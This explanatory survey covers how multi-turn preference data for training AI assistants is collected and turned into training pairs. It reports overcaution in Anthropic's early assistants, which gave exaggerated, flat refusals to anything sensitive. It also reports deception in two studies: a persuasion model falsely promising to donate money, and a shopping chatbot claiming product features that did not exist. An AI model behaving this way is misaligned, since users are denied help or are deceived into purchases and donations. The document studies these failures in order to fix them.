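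Kirk and colleagues also looked for features of a reply that affected its score. They read contests between GPT-4 and Cohere's Command, the model with the highest win rate, and listed the features that seemed to matter. They then tested these features on all 30,049 opening replies. With the other features held constant, an extra 100 characters was associated with a score 2.7 points higher, a numbered or bulleted list with one 7.2 points higher, and a closing question with one 2.6 points higher. Line breaks were associated with a score 10.8 points lower, and phrases that signal a refusal with one 9.0 points lower. Replies that named the model or its maker, or used stock phrases about being an AI, also scored a few points lower.

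Together, these features explained less than 6% of the variation in scores, so most of it came from the content, the topic or how generous the participant was. The analysis did not control for which model wrote each reply, so lists, for example, may have scored higher partly because better models write more of them. Kirk and colleagues recommend more sophisticated analyses that would separate style from substance.

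At least one model refused in 9% of the conversations, and in those, participants chose a model that had not refused 73% of the time. This does not by itself show that people disliked refusals, because if one reply in four is a refusal, picking at random would select a model that had not refused 75% of the time. The 9-point penalty for refusals in the analysis of all opening replies is better evidence.

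PRISM's main safeguard against these mixtures was its instruction to models to keep replies under 50 words. The hard cap behind it, at 200 to 256 *tokens* (the word fragments that models read and write), still allowed large differences in length. The instruction also created a new difference between models, because some revealed it. Three participants who greeted a Claude model with "Hello" got replies promising to stay under 50 words, and they scored them 24, 100 and 1.

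Using several models does not guarantee variety either. Five of PRISM's models, from OpenAI, Mistral and the OpenAssistant project, each answered "hello" with the same sentence at least once.

### Matching the replies to the training

The top-ranked human-written replies are a sensible choice for supervised fine-tuning. The assistant learns to reproduce them directly, so no reward model has to score unfamiliar text, and volunteers can write good answers that the current model would never produce. The rankings only need to identify the best replies, so it does little harm if the lower-ranked replies have faults that no model would have.

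For a reward model that will guide reinforcement learning, most of the pairs should come from the assistant being trained. The reward model will have to compare replies like these, and because they share one style, it is less likely to learn style in place of quality. Developers need to collect new pairs as training changes the assistant, since its replies will become less like the ones people compared. They also need a tie option or a threshold, because many pairs will be nearly identical and would otherwise add random labels.

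Negatively correlated samples suit the narrower purpose of learning how people's values differ or adapting an assistant to a particular group. The replies are meant to differ in values, so developers can learn something about a person from that person's choice between them. They can probably learn less about accuracy, because the instruction doesn't ask for better or worse answers. Including an ordinary reply in every set, as Community Alignment does at the opening turn, would show when people don't want the alternatives.

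Replies from several models are most useful for comparing the models themselves, which was one of PRISM's aims. They can also help early in training, when the assistant's own samples are all poor and a stronger model can supply good ones. A developer who trains a reward model on them should at least check how well length and formatting alone predict which reply is preferred. If those features predict it nearly as well as the reward model does, the reward model may have learned little else.

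Many datasets mix these sources, and PRISM does so by design. For every pair, a reward model normally converts a given difference in score into the same probability that a person will prefer the higher-scoring reply. Bakshi and colleagues found that this kind of assumption fails for whole models, since the odds between two versions of one model were about 1.37 times as steep as their scores implied. They hypothesize that reward models trained on both kinds of pair could have the same problem.

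Developers who train a reward model on PRISM can check whether it relies on recognising which model wrote a reply by measuring its accuracy separately on opening and later turns. A reward model that does this could still be highly accurate on opening turns. On later turns, one model wrote both replies, so accuracy there is a better guide to how the reward model will perform in reinforcement learning.

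## Which conversation histories end up in the data

In choose-and-continue collection, each reply an annotator picks becomes part of the history for judging later replies. If the cook planning a nut-free dinner sees baked apples and almond cake and picks the apples, the next message will be about apples. The almond cake is labeled as the worse reply, and the conversation never continues from it. If it had, the cook would probably have complained about the nuts and the assistant would have tried to correct its mistake. The dataset contains neither that complaint nor a comparison between a good correction and a bad one.

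### A worked example

Suppose that 30% of an assistant's replies are flawed, and that an annotator sees two replies at each turn and picks a sound one whenever there is one. The conversation then continues from a flawed reply only when both are flawed, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The chance that the first four turns all continue from sound replies is 0.91⁴, or 69%, so 31% of the histories that reach the fifth turn contain a flaw. When the same assistant talks to a user and gives one reply per turn, the chance of four sound replies is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so 76% of histories contain a flaw.

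The gap is wider for histories with two or more flaws, which make up only 4% of recorded histories but 35% of those where the model answers alone. Users are most likely to object right after a mistake, and these turns are also rarer in the data. The latest reply is flawed in 9% of recorded histories, against 30% when the model answers alone. Only 15% of the flawed replies the assistant writes during collection receive a follow-up.

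An assistant learns to recover from mistakes by training on pairs whose history contains one. These data have fewer such pairs than it would need for its real conversations, but the shortage matters less if training lowers its flaw rate. If that rate fell from 30% to 9%, its conversations would have flawed histories exactly as often as the recorded ones do.

The calculation assumes that flaws occur independently. But two samples from one model share the same knowledge, so when one reply to a question is flawed, the other often is too, and the annotator has no sound reply to pick. The table shows how much the result changes under this and other assumptions.

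| Replies at each turn | Chance that the conversation continues from a flawed reply | Histories with a flaw after four turns |
|---|---|---|
| One, nobody chooses | 30% | 76% |
| Two, annotator picks a sound one if possible | 9% | 31% |
| Two, as above, but a flaw in one raises the chance of a flaw in the other to 65% | 19.5% | 58% |
| Two, as above with independent flaws, but 12% of picks are random | 11.5% | 39% |
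| Four, annotator picks a sound one if possible | 0.8% | 3% |
| Two, annotator picks a flawed one if possible | 51% | 94% |

The last column stays the same even if flaws also depend on earlier flaws, because the chance that a history contains at least one flaw depends only on how often the assistant makes a mistake when everything before was sound. If one mistake leads to another, the flawed histories contain more mistakes but are no more common.

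The example also assumes that annotators notice the flaws. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check facts, and found that the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing broken web links. If annotators can't see a flaw, they won't filter it out when they choose a reply or object to it in their next message. The histories in choose-and-continue data may therefore contain many mistakes, but few that a user has pointed out.

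### Conversations that improve and conversations that get worse

Anthropic's red-teamers continued each conversation from the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues write that conversations go "up" in desirability in the helpfulness data and "down" in the red-teaming data. They present this as a consequence of the procedure and do not report how much the quality of replies changed from turn to turn.

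Bai and colleagues trace one problem partly to this. Many of their early assistants gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers wanted an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator". But they write that beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request looks like.

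The last row of the table helps explain this. If "flawed" means harmful, only 6% of the red-teaming histories that reach the fifth turn contain four harmless replies, compared with 24% when nobody chooses which reply continues the conversation. The data therefore include many conversations in which the assistant has already given in, and few in which it refused well and the user argued back. The labels still mark the less harmful of two replies as better, so an assistant can learn from the data to stop after giving in, but it can learn much less about politely holding a position over several turns.

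Selection is only one possible cause. Bai and colleagues also point out that a flat "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on red-teaming prompts and is easier to learn than being helpful. That would be true whichever reply the conversation continued from. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, without changing the histories.

Their longer-term plan was to have red-teamers pick the best reply instead of the worst. In early trials, some crowdworkers found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful answer and made errors as a result.

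### One opening judgement in PRISM

PRISM's participants selected a model as well as a reply when they scored the opening turn, so the 19,161 later turns show each model only with people who had just preferred it. A weak model that was preferred in a few openings could score as well at later turns as a strong one. The later turns also leave out conversations in which a model opened badly but would have recovered when challenged.

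Popular models also supply more of the later data. In PRISM's US sample, people chose the most popular model in 45% of the openings in which it appeared. An even split among four replies would be 25%, so that model continued about 1.8 times as many conversations as it would have by chance.

Kirk and colleagues call this a "funnel towards a preferred model". Models that lose early drop out of the average, so the rise in scores after the opening turn doesn't mean that models improve as a conversation goes on.

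The participant's choice of opening reply, which decides the model for the rest of the conversation, is noisy. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a model of choice to the 7,990 PRISM openings that had at least two replies, and estimated that 12% of choices were *lapses*, made at random regardless of the options. Taken literally, this means about 960 conversations got their model by chance. With four replies on offer, a random pick would still be the participant's favourite a quarter of the time, which leaves roughly 720 conversations, or 9%, with a model the participant liked less. Some of these lapses are probably random tie-breaks.

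Technical failures also had lasting effects. A model that timed out on the opening message was excluded from the whole conversation. In PRISM-X, where all four conversations stayed open, Kirk, Liu and colleagues found that a technical error in a model's first reply was associated with a rating about 55 points lower on a 100-point scale. An error in the second turn was associated with a smaller drop, and one from the third turn onwards had a negligible effect. The large first-turn drop is unsurprising, because an early failure leaves the participant with little else to judge. Still, it shows that one bad opening reply can greatly affect a model's rating even when the model isn't excluded.

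PRISM's later turns are therefore best suited to studying what people want from a model they already like.

### Following up the rejected replies

A full tree avoids this selection by extending replies whether or not people preferred them. In the worked example, if every reply received a follow-up, people's preferences would not affect which conversations continued, and 76% of the histories would contain a flaw after four turns. At the second turn, 30% of the histories would end in a flawed reply, compared with 9% in choose-and-continue collection.

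OpenAssistant Conversations comes close to this design. Under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues published, the platform asked for up to two assistant replies to each user message and one user message after each reply, without waiting for a winning reply to be chosen. The target tree size was nine messages, exactly enough for two complete turns: a prompt, two replies, a follow-up to each, and two replies to each follow-up. Kilcher and colleagues changed the settings during the project, and some trees filled unevenly.

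Some selection remains because three volunteers reviewed each reply, and the platform accepted it only if their reviews gave it a high enough score. Deleting a message also removed everything beneath it, including acceptable messages. In a sample of 74,781 messages from five languages, 3,422 (4.6%) had failed moderation. Most were not toxic, and Kilcher and colleagues suggest that some were removed for factual errors or poor grammar. The worst replies are therefore missing from the histories, but this filter is far milder than one that drops half or more of the replies at every turn.

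The follow-ups also come from different people. A volunteer who reads the almond cake reply doesn't have a friend with a nut allergy, and may ask about the oven temperature. The guidelines encouraged this variety, including changing the original intent or the subject. The platform also kept prompting volunteers for a next message, even when a disappointed user might have stopped writing. The tree's continuation of a rejected reply is therefore plausible, but not always what the original reader would have written.

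Developers can still select branches after a tree has been collected. Kilcher and colleagues trained one of their Falcon models only on top-ranked threads, which left out the rejected branches. Those branches remain in the dataset, so another developer can still train on them. That isn't possible with PRISM, where follow-ups to the rejected replies were never written.

A cheaper compromise between the two designs is to let annotators choose the reply in most turns and continue from a random one in one turn out of five. In the worked example, this would raise the share of flawed histories after four turns from 31% to 43%. Since the designers would know the odds, they could give the random continuations extra weight when estimating what unselected conversations look like. However, annotators would sometimes have to continue from a reply they had just marked down.

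### Recorded histories and the assistant's own

Even in unselected histories, a different model, an earlier version of the assistant or a volunteer wrote the replies, while the trained assistant will have to continue from its own. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, call this mismatch *covariate shift* and propose REFUEL, a training method in which the assistant generates the whole conversation itself.

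Their experiment gives an idea of how large the effect is. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations of up to five turns, with a larger Llama model playing the user. Some versions learned to reply to recorded histories and others to histories they had produced themselves. GPT-4 then compared each version's replies with the untrained model's on 500 test conversations. In the table, RLOO, DPO and REBEL are training algorithms, and the figures are the percentage of comparisons each version won.

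| Training | Average over five turns, recorded histories | Average over five turns, own histories | Fifth turn, recorded histories | Fifth turn, own histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, last reply only | 44.3 | 48.0 | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| DPO, last reply only | 51.6 | 53.7 | 48.8 | 52.4 |
| REBEL, last reply only | 51.5 | 54.2 | 48.4 | 57.8 |
| REBEL (recorded) and REFUEL (own), replies at every turn | 54.2 | 56.3–56.6 | 54.6 | 58.6–59.4 |

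Training the assistant on its own histories raised its win rate by about 2 to 4 points on average and by 4 to 9 points at the fifth turn. At the first turn, where there is no history, three of the four versions did slightly worse. With 500 conversations, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so any one of these gaps could be mostly noise, but the averages all improved. Some of the gain may also come from practice with the simulated user, because the same model played the user in training and in the test.

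Gao and colleagues ran a second test on the Anthropic dialogues that crowdworkers had steered, with the users' messages fixed in advance. When they trained only on the last reply, using the model's own histories gained about half a point (80.2% against 79.6% for REBEL). When they trained at every turn, the gain was 4.2 points. Because the messages were fixed, users couldn't object to a mistake, so this test leaves out most of what recovering from one involves.

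Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on how much the mismatch can cost. Let *H* be the number of turns, *R* the largest possible reward at a turn, and *ε* the amount by which the assistant's choice of replies at a turn differs from that of the model behind the recorded conversations. The difference in total reward between the two is then at most

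*R* × (*Hε*₀ + (*H* − 1)*ε*₁ + … + *ε*₍H−1₎).

An early deviation counts more because it alters the history of every later turn. If *ε* is the same at every turn, the sum is *ε* × *H*(*H* + 1)/2, which is 10*ε* for four turns and 36*ε* for eight. This is a worst case, and a conversation would lose much less if the user caught the error and the assistant corrected it.

Wang and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to tutor a simulated student in mathematics. The student reached the right answer in 85.0% of cases after the model trained on recorded histories and 89.3% after it trained on its own. On a document-editing task, the same change lowered a score for overlap with the target text from 33.8 to 26.1. They attribute the drop to the simulated user, which tended to accept bad edits. With a simulator trained to behave more realistically, the scores rose to 91.5% for tutoring and 34.6 for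 editing. The editing score is barely better than with recorded histories, and the more realistic simulator had learned from a larger model's conversations, not from people's.

Experiments that change only the conversation history suggest that it affects later replies, but unevenly. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) took five long role-playing conversations, kept the user's messages, and rewrote the character's replies to be better or worse. Four models then continued each version. Better histories raised their average score by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and worse ones lowered it by about 0.13. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a similar test on models' own earlier replies. Changing these replies affected later results in most of the failing conversations examined, but only changes at some positions in a conversation mattered.

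A mistake can also reinforce itself. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model that continues from its own earlier transmissions with one that continues from the real controller's. The two performed alike with three light sets of instructions. With one overly detailed set, the model continuing from its own history began answering with bare acknowledgements, and each one made the next more likely. Its performance fell within ten turns and did not recover over the remaining 26. At one point it answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff, which it produced correctly when given the real history. The real history led to a different error. The model copied the controller's habit of volunteering wind and pressure readings, but made up the numbers.

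None of these experiments isolates the effect of continuing from preferred replies, because they vary who wrote the history, not how annotators selected the replies in it. A direct test would use the same model to collect two sets of conversations, one continuing from the annotator's preferred reply at each turn and the other from a random reply. It would then train an assistant on each set and compare how well the two assistants correct themselves after a user points out a mistake.

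## What a ranking at every turn rewards, and what it misses

Ranking replies at every turn lets annotators judge the assistant's earlier replies, which final-turn data include only as context. But an annotator ranking replies at the second turn usually has not seen how the conversation continues, so the label rewards the reply that looks better at that point, even though the other may lead to a better conversation.

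### What labels on earlier turns add

The opening reply sets the assistant's interpretation of the request, and the rest of the conversation builds on it. Single-question comparisons also cover opening replies, but the users never responded to them. Labelling every turn records both the judgement of the opening reply and the user's reaction to it, so researchers can check whether the openings people prefer later lead to complaints.

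Clarifying questions also tend to come early. Suppose the assistant asks one at the second turn and the only label is at the fourth. Training on that label can teach the assistant to make good use of the user's answer, but not whether to ask. Learning whether to ask requires comparing the question with a sibling reply that attempts the task without asking.

Users often correct the assistant, and labels at every turn cover more of its responses to those corrections. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, used a language model to classify messages in two sets of chat logs, one from people using OpenAI's models and one from Microsoft's Bing Chat. About 18% of users' messages corrected the assistant, and another 5% rephrased a request. In conversations where a person played the assistant, the figures were 3% and 4%, although the tasks were somewhat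 different. Final-turn data include a judged response to a correction only if the correction comes in the user's last message. If a five-turn conversation contains one correction, equally likely to come in any of the four follow-up messages, there is a one in four chance that it comes in the last.

Developers can work around this by comparing final replies in conversations of various lengths, but that doesn't provide several judgements by one person in one conversation. Suppose that people who care about brevity pick the shorter of two replies three times in four, and everyone else picks it half the time. Choosing the shorter reply once multiplies the odds that the person cares about brevity by 1.5, and choosing it three times in a row multiplies them by about 3.4. The second figure assumes the choices are independent, but three choices in one conversation about dinner may depend more on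 the topic than on the person.

No published experiment appears to have compared assistants trained on labels at every turn with assistants trained on final-turn labels, using the same number of judgements for each. *MUSIC* comes fairly close, but its extra data are synthetic. Li and colleagues trained one reward model on about 73,000 pairs, most of which were single-turn or differed only at the final turn. They trained another for the same number of steps on those pairs plus about 31,000 pairs of whole conversations that differed at up to five turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the user and assistant turns in the new conversations. In the worse conversation of each pair, it made up a slightly different request at every turn and answered that instead of the user's.

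Li and colleagues then had each reward model pick the best of two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now acting as judge, preferred the conversations guided by the second reward model, and that model's advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. On RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test of reward models, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2%, with the largest gain on reasoning questions, from 78.6% to 82.5%.

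The second reward model had about 42% more pairs to learn from, and a single model both wrote the extra data and judged the results, so both factors may have contributed to the gain. Each reply in the worse conversations also answered a question the user hadn't asked, which an annotator labelling one turn at a time would have caught. The experiment supports including contrasts at earlier turns, but it gives little reason to prefer judgements of whole conversations over judgements of each reply.

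### A worked example of a short-sighted label

Suppose a cook asks for a pudding recipe. To an American, a pudding is usually a kind of custard, while in Britain it can be any dessert. One reply guesses and gives a recipe for chocolate custard. The other asks which kind the cook means. The volunteer annotators see only the request and the two replies, and 60% prefer the recipe because it looks finished. A reward model fitted to these labels will score the recipe higher, and reinforcement learning will then make the assistant guess more often.

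We can compare how both replies turn out by the end of the conversation, using invented numbers. An outcome scores 1 if the cook gets a suitable recipe and 0 if not, minus 0.1 if the cook had to wait through an extra exchange. The guess is right half the time, while asking the clarifying question first leads to a suitable recipe 90% of the time.

```
pudding request --+-- custard recipe                60% prefer it on sight
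                  |     +-- suits the cook (50%)     1
                  |     +-- does not suit (50%)      0
                  |         average                  0.5
                  |
                  +-- "Which kind do you mean?"     40% prefer it on sight
                        +-- suits the cook (90%)     1 - 0.1 =  0.9
                        +-- does not suit (10%)      0 - 0.1 = -0.1
                            average                  0.8
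```

Passing values back up the tree means scoring the outcomes at the ends of its branches and giving each earlier reply the average score of the outcomes below it. In a deeper tree, this averaging repeats turn by turn up to the opening replies. In this example, the question gets 0.8 and the recipe gets 0.5, which reverses the label.

The reversal appears only when both replies have follow-ups. If the question had none, there would be no average to compare with the recipe's 0.5. This happens in choose-and-continue collection whenever the recipe wins, because nobody writes a follow-up to the losing reply.

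One follow-up to each reply is not enough either. The question scores at most 0.9, so it beats the recipe only when it leads to a suitable recipe and the guess fails, which happens 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time. A developer who labelled each pair by comparing a single outcome for each reply would still be training the assistant to guess, however many pairs there were. When the question loses, it usually loses by only 0.1, and when it wins, it wins by 0.9, but a win-or-lose label doesn't record the margin. Averaging each reply's scores over several users before comparing them takes the margins into account.

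| Follow-ups to each reply | Chance that the question has the higher average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 5 | 88% |

Who judges the replies also matters. PRISM's participants judged replies to their own messages, so a British cook would have seen that custard was wrong. If cooks always chose the recipe when it suited them, and one in five chose it even when it didn't, the split would again be 60:40. Cooks who know what they meant would make fewer errors, but most would still choose the recipe.

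The weakest assumption in the example is that a wrong guess ends the conversation. The cook could write back that it is the wrong sort of pudding. If that correction worked as well as an answer to the clarifying question, the outcome would be worth 0.8 on average, and the guess would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Guessing would then be the better reply, because it needs an extra exchange only half the time. The clarifying question is still better if a wrong recipe lowers that 0.8 by more than 0.2, perhaps because the cook doesn't notice the mistake until the custard is on the stove.

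Corrections may also work less well than that. Shaikh and colleagues estimated a 12% chance that a turn in the WildChat logs contained a correction, a restatement or a similar sign of trouble, and a 30% chance after one such turn. If three corrections in ten failed, the guess would be worth 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.8, the same as the question. The 30% is only a rough guide to how often corrections fail, since some requests are hard enough to cause repeated trouble whatever the assistant does. Still, the preference for the recipe isn't necessarily a mistake, and only the follow-ups can show whether it is.

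### Do people and datasets really prefer the guess?

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue against judging one turn at a time, mainly by pointing to clarifying questions. A rater can hardly tell whether asking was better than answering until they see how the user reacts and what the assistant does next.

Some evidence suggests that existing labels favour replies without questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) examined UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset judged by a language model, and found questions in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. They then trained a Mistral model on the dataset with DPO and had it play the supporter in conversations with people in distress. As training went on, the model agreed less and less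 with human supporters about when to ask a question.

The count included every kind of question, and better replies may contain fewer questions for reasons unrelated to clarifying. Human raters don't always penalize questions, and in PRISM they scored replies that ended with a question slightly higher than others. Most of those questions probably followed a complete answer, whereas a clarifying question takes the place of one.

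### Labels that wait for the next turn

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested labels that take later turns into account. They used short factual questions that people had typed into Google, many of which have several right answers depending on what the person meant. For instance, a question about football could be about either of two sports.

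For each request, a fine-tuned model wrote six candidate clarifying questions. Simulated users, one for each meaning of the request, then answered every candidate, and another model gave its final answer to each user. Zhang and colleagues ranked the candidates by how many users got the answer they wanted and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. For comparison, they ranked the same candidates with Starling, a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The F1 scores in the table measure how well the answers users received matched the answers they wanted, over 1,960 test questions.

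| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO on Starling's single-turn ranking | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO on rankings after simulated turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Can ask or answer, DPO on rankings after simulated turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

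Ranking replies after the simulated turns, rather than at a single turn, raised scores by 4.4 to 5.6 points on all three models. The gap between asking and answering directly is larger but harder to interpret, because users in the test could not correct a wrong direct answer. The simulated users, played by GPT-4, also knew the answer they were looking for. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that gave it away outright, but hints may have remained. F1 rose even on questions with only one meaning, where there should have been little to clarify. For Llama 3, it rose from 31.2 with direct answers to 42.9 with the best clarifying questions.

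Some of the 4 to 6 points may come from a better match with the task, because Starling had learned general preferences, while the other rankings used known answers to the same kind of question as the test. Looking ahead also did not always help. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the candidates by the probability the model assigned to the right answer after the user's reply, Llama 2 scored 27.2, slightly worse than with Starling.

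Learning when to ask proved harder than learning what to ask. In the last row of the table, the rankings included a direct answer as well as questions, and ties went to the direct answer to discourage needless asking. The Llama 2 model trained on these rankings asked a question on 56% of requests. Its decisions about whether to ask matched human labels of which requests were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a system that asked equally often at random.

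The method also depends on several people making the same request. The ambiguous test questions had 3.7 accepted answers on average, so a direct answer could satisfy only some of the people asking, but one good clarifying question could help all of them. Zhang and colleagues designed the procedure so that human annotators could follow it, each answering the clarifying questions and seeing the result, but no annotators followed it in their experiments.

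### Searching a conversation tree for engagement

In a tree several turns deep, longer-term consequences can count. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) grew such trees by letting a model talk to a simulated user. The model supported someone in distress in one task and tried to persuade someone to donate up to $2 to a children's charity in the other. At each step, the search chose a promising reply, generated a simulated user message and three new replies, and continued the conversation towards its end.

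A conversation counted as a success if the distressed user had no negative thoughts left to express, or if the user asked to donate agreed. The search passed each result back to every reply that had led to it, so a reply's score reflected how often it led to success. Wang and colleagues then used DPO to train the model on pairs of sibling replies, one scored higher than the other. In 128 simulated conversations, the share of distressed users who expressed all their negative thoughts rose from 64% to 80%, and the average donation rose from $0.58 to $1.29.

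Two annotators also ranked 160 of the training pairs for each task without seeing how the conversations continued. Agreement among the two annotators and the dataset's own label, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.67 for emotional support and 0.59 for persuasion. When the annotators disagreed with the dataset, they often called a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that they couldn't foresee where each reply would lead. If so, these are the pairs where looking ahead helps most. But the search allowed only one simulated user message after each reply, so some of the tree's preferences may also be noise between equally good replies.

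Results with real people were much weaker. Five participants used the original or the trained supporter for a week, which gave 19 usable conversations. The average supportiveness rating was 7.4 out of 10 for the trained model and 7.0 for the original. With so few conversations, we can't tell whether this difference is due to chance.

One of the published pairs illustrates a different risk. After a user thanks the model for information about the charity, the preferred reply says that the model will donate $2 itself and invites the user to do the same. The rejected reply is a plain "You're welcome!" The promise is false, because a language model has no money to donate. The simulated user presumably donated more often after hearing it, so the search gave that reply a higher value. An annotator judging that turn on its own might well have marked the reply down. Values passed up a search tree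 depend on the final score, so they can reward dishonesty that an annotator's direct label can catch.

### One judgement for the whole conversation

Developers can also train directly on comparisons of whole conversations, without passing values back to individual replies. Shani and colleagues did this with a small model playing a teacher and another playing a student with particular learning habits. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, supplied the preferences by comparing finished lessons. As a baseline, the researchers sampled two teacher replies at each turn and had a model label them by their likely effect on the lesson. For a second baseline, they continued the lesson from both replies and compared the outcomes, much like the tree in the worked example.

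The continued lessons made no visible difference. With ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward model, the teacher trained on them won 48.5% of comparisons with the teacher trained on immediate labels. The teacher trained on whole-lesson preferences won 60.1% of comparisons with the immediate-label teacher and 59.2% with the continued-lesson teacher. Another model, Flan-T5 XL, judged the comparisons.

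Shani and colleagues suggest that an estimate of where a reply leads becomes outdated as training changes the assistant that will continue from it. The pudding example illustrates another possible reason: if each reply received only one continuation, comparing the two outcomes would have been a noisy way to find the better reply. Their whole-conversation method avoids outdated estimates by generating new lessons with the current teacher throughout training.

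The advantage also varied with the size of the model. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, a 3-billion-parameter teacher trained on whole lessons beat its counterpart trained on immediate labels 82% of the time, but a 770-million-parameter teacher won only 55% of the time. An algorithm that had the current teacher compete against itself, without a reward model, did better at both sizes, winning 95% and 72% of the time. Every judge in the study was a language model, and Gemini Ultra had also supplied the training preferences, so these figures measure how well the teachers learned what Gemini preferred.

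*INTERMT* is a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, with 32,459 sets of human annotations. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) used models with image tools to generate branching trees of questions and answers. People then scored individual turns on four qualities, such as how well the text matched the images, and whole conversations on five, including whether the assistant had completed the crucial steps. Judge models trained on turn-level labels predicted human preferences better than those trained on whole conversations, which often missed finer distinctions.

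This is the best evidence that labels at every turn can be largely sufficient on their own. Chen and colleagues also found that training on more of the early turns improved predictions of people's preferences at later ones, although the benefit shrank for turns further ahead. Some of that gain may come from having more data. Judgements of whole conversations predicted turn-level preferences better than the reverse, so the turn labels did not capture everything people thought about a conversation. Some assistants produced plausible, high-scoring replies while drifting from the user's request and leaving out key steps.

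Turn-level labels are not a better training target just because they are easier to predict. An image that doesn't match its caption is obvious at once, but a missing step may become apparent only several turns later. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compared turn-level and whole-conversation judgements of chatbots and found that each worked in some cases and failed in others. Choosing between two replies after every message was good at detecting small differences and changes during a conversation, while rating whole conversations better captured their overall quality.

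### When a label on sight is enough

For many requests, a rater can judge almost everything that matters by reading the reply. Someone who asks for a nut-free pasta recipe that takes half an hour can check the recipe for both. In the pudding example, if a wrong guess is final, answering directly is better than asking whenever the guess is right more than 80% of the time. Raters who prefer the direct answer on sight are then choosing the better reply, and following up the clarifying question would be wasted effort. A label on a single reply also identifies which reply was good or bad, whereas with one rating for a ten-turn conversation, the training procedure has to work out which turns deserved it.

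Chat logs partly support this argument. In the figures from Shaikh and colleagues, more than three-quarters of users' messages neither corrected the assistant nor restated a request. But users who give up don't leave a correction. Among people with several conversations in WildChat, 10.7% of sessions began by repeating or correcting a request from the previous half hour. Requests may also be ambiguous more often than they seem. Annotators who looked for other readings of the Google questions that Zhang and colleagues used found them for about 56% of the questions.

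Assistants can already handle an ambiguous request by covering several readings at once, such as giving the cook recipes for both a custard and a sponge, and annotators can judge that reply immediately. This works for two possible meanings but not for twenty, and it gives the user more to read. Shaikh and colleagues found that assistants asked for clarification in only 2% of their messages, while 45% contained more than the user had reasonably asked for.

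Ratings given as soon as someone reads a reply are least reliable when the user acts on the reply and learns the result later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 200 people to shop with the help of a chatbot. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see whether a product met it. Half the participants used a model trained on simulated ratings given right after the conversation, and the other half used one trained on simulated ratings given after the buyer had learned something about how the purchase turned out.

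| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the buyer, from −1 (unsuitable purchase) to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Immediately after the conversation, people were about equally happy with both chatbots. The model trained on immediate ratings had learned to make products sound better than they were, sometimes claiming features they lacked. A longer conversation tree might not have exposed this, because participants gave their first rating after the conversation had ended and changed their minds only when they found out what they had bought.

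## Turning ranked trees into training pairs and losses

Reward models and DPO both train on pairs of replies, so a developer must first split a ranked tree into examples, each with a history, a better reply and a worse reply. If annotators ranked pasta above curry, baked apples above almond cake, and cream above stock in the full nine-message cooking tree, its three sibling sets give three examples.

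| History | Better reply | Worse reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner question | Pasta | Curry |
| Dinner question, pasta, dessert question | Baked apples | Almond cake |
| Dinner question, curry, coconut milk question | Cream | Stock |

No example compares apples with cream, because they are replies to different messages. Curry is the rejected reply in the first row and part of the history in the last, so the assistant learns both to prefer pasta and to give good advice to someone who is cooking the curry anyway.

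A set of *K* ranked sibling replies gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 training pairs, because each reply can pair with *K* − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Three replies give three pairs, four give six and eight give 28.

### The reward-model loss

Kilcher and colleagues trained OpenAssistant's reward model on all the pairs in each set, following InstructGPT. The *loss* is the number that training tries to make small:

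loss(*θ*) = −[2 / (*K*(*K* − 1))] × E[ log σ( *r*_θ(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*_θ(*x*, *y*_l) ) ]

Here *x* is the history, including the user's latest message, *y*_w is the better reply, and *y*_l is the worse one. The reward model gives a reply the score *r*_θ(*x*, *y*), where *θ* is the model's adjustable weights. The function σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*d*) converts the difference between two scores into the model's predicted probability that people prefer *y*_w. E is an average over pairs, and the fraction in front is one divided by the number of pairs in the set.

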